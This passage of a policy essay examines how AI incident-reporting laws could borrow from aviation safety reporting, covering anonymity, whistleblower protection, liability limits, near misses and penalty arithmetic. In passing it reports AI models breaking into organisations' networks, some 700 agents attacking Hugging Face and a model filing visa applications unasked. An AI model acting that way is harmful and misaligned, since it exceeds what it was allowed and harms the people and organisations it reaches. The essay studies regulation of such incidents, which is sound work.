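NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among the tens of thousands of people who file reports, but an AI regulator may hear from only a handful of companies. If six developers file reports and only one runs its tests the way a report describes, readers will know which company filed it. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both provide for annual summaries with identifying details removed, and those summaries may have to be vague to keep companies anonymous.

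Companies may not need anonymity if nobody can use their reports against them. The regulator also has good reason to want the company's name, since it may need to call a developer whose model is still attacking someone. A small industry therefore strengthens the case for limiting how a report can be used, as Moran's rule does, rather than promising to conceal who wrote it.

Other developers still need to learn what went wrong, and the AI rules are weaker than aviation's in this respect. NASA's aviation reporting program sent alerts in its first three months. Illinois's first summary isn't due until January 2029, and the state's reporting rules don't require officials to warn other developers of a specific hazard. A short technical warning could describe a flaw in a common testing tool without identifying who discovered it.

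### Companies report, but employees know

A pilot who reports his own mistake wants to protect his licence, but an AI incident report comes from a company, usually after managers and lawyers have discussed it. Forgiving the company doesn't protect the engineer who left a test connected to the internet, even though that engineer may be the first person to know about the mistake.

Existing law partly protects people who report AI risks. California's SB 53 bars retaliation against employees responsible for managing risk who report their concerns, if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general or to federal authorities, and large developers must also offer them an anonymous internal channel. Kodama and Chen add that California protects all employees who report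 suspected violations of the law, and that European whistleblower protection was due to cover AI Act violations from August 2026.

These rules protect an engineer from punishment for speaking up, but they don't clearly protect her from being dismissed for an honest mistake she reveals. An AI law could forbid such dismissals except in cases of serious misconduct, as European aviation law does.

This would also put more pressure on companies to report. If 20 employees know about an incident and each independently has a 5% chance of telling the regulator, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. In the earlier example, raising the chance of discovery from 20% to 64% would increase the average cost of not reporting from $2m to $6.4m. The regulator could then charge more for a reported failure and companies would still report, so they would have a stronger reason to take care.

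Companies may respond by telling fewer people or writing less down. A duty to preserve transcripts would limit the damage. The protection should also cover contractors, because outside firms help run some of the tests. Leniency is still easier to justify for individuals than for companies. Engineers rarely decide how much to spend on safety, so forgiving their honest mistakes does little to weaken the incentives of the people who do.

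### Accidents that companies cannot pay for

Under the July FRONTIER Act, a company that spent at least $1bn on AI can count as a large developer with revenue of just over $50m in three years. The bill's threshold for catastrophic property damage is $1bn, about 20 times that revenue. Such a company might be unable to pay for an accident that large, so the threat of a lawsuit may give it too little reason to prevent one.

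A liability shield would remove a real incentive for very large developers to prevent a $1bn accident, because they could pay for one. The bill has a category for these companies, which have revenue above $5bn over three years. Defenders of liability limits could reasonably argue that a shield makes little difference for a small developer, because the victims of a catastrophe would never have received full payment.

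The limit on what companies can pay is a better argument for acting before an accident. The three main bills in Congress would let regulators require audits or block a dangerous model, and reports of near misses would help them decide when to do so. Protecting those reports would seldom prevent a large claim for damages, because a near miss hurts nobody. A regulator could therefore fully protect reports of near misses and still hold companies liable for harm.

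Such a rule, like China's, depends partly on luck. A company whose model breaks into a hospital's network is protected if the model stops there, but not if it shuts down a ventilator. The difference is easier to defend here because people who have suffered harm need compensation. They may also need to be told about the break-in, since the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed. A law could make the company's report to the regulator inadmissible in court and still require the company to notify its victims.

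Moran's bill includes near misses, but only if a serious incident was reasonably likely and something other than the developer's safeguards, such as a user's incompetence, prevented it. This spares companies from reporting every attack they block. But regulators would not hear about a model that got past four safeguards and was stopped by the fifth, even though other developers might have only four.

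### Telling honest failure from carelessness

Hudson's substitution test works only if there are similarly trained people to compare someone with. Airline pilots have thousands of peers, written procedures and standard training, yet the FAA and the NTSB disagreed about Captain Merrell. An investigator at an AI company has few comparable cases and no long-established practice. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that the severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits in OpenAI's proposed federal framework rely on methods that do not yet exist.

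Investigators can avoid some of this difficulty by checking whether a company reported on time, kept its transcripts, repaired the flaw and followed its published safety plan, rather than judging character. The plan is especially useful because, like a researcher's original records, it predates the outcome. But judging a company by its plan gives it a reason to write a vague one. Independent audits could discourage this. The White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues.

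Where doubt remains, reducing the penalty is safer than cancelling it. In the earlier worked example, care cost $0.1m and cut the chance of failure from 10% to 4%. The regulator charged careless firms $1.9m and forgave everyone else, but it recognised only half of the carelessness, so firms stopped taking care. Now suppose that every firm not found careless pays a smaller charge, x, for a reported failure. In millions of dollars, the average costs are

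careless firm: 0.1 × (0.5 × 1.9 + 0.5x) = 0.095 + 0.05x

careful firm: 0.1 + 0.04x

Carelessness costs a firm more than taking care once x is above $0.5m. A careless firm would then pay about $1.2m on average for a reported failure, still less than the $2m it could expect to lose by hiding it, so careful and careless firms alike would report. The regulator could get firms to take care and report failures without having to identify every careless firm.

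Such a penalty would be somewhat unfair, since a company that did everything right would still pay about $0.5m for bad luck. Unfairness to a company is easier to accept than unfairness to a pilot, who might lose his livelihood. The penalty would also have to be for the failure itself, which current American AI laws mostly don't punish unless the company broke its own plan.

### One flaw, many failures

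Unlike a pilot's slip, which affects one flight, a flaw in an AI model exists in every copy, and people may be using thousands of copies at once. This makes delay more dangerous. It also makes reports more valuable than most aviation reports, because a single report can lead to a repair that protects every user.

Suppose a flaw causes harm once in every million tasks and people give the model ten million tasks a day. The model then causes ten harmful incidents a day. If the developer keeps the model running until the reporting deadline, the number of incidents after discovery depends on how long the law gives the developer to report.

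| Deadline | Incidents between discovery and report |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | 10 |
| 72 hours | 30 |
| 7 days | 70 |
| 15 days | 150 |

A company could repair the flaw before it reports, and reporting the flaw doesn't stop the model. Leniency should therefore depend on how quickly the company contains the problem as well as how quickly it tells the regulator. Moran's bill calls for faster reports when serious harm is imminent or continuing, but its protection for reports doesn't depend on the company stopping the model.

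A first failure is also hard to define when a model runs as many copies. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, and a Claude model submitted 20 visa applications over several months. If a regulator counted each action as a separate failure, a company could use up its first-failure waiver within seconds. If the regulator counted all of a model's actions as one failure, the company could keep its waiver while the harm continued for months.

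It would be fairer to count causes and give the company one chance to fix each. Failures with the same cause would count as one until the company had time to stop the model after it learned, or should have learned, of the flaw. Any later failure from that cause would count as a new one and get no waiver. A developer that publishes its model's weights would need a different rule, because it can warn the people who downloaded the model but cannot repair or withdraw their copies. The regulator would have to judge that developer mostly by the care it took before release.
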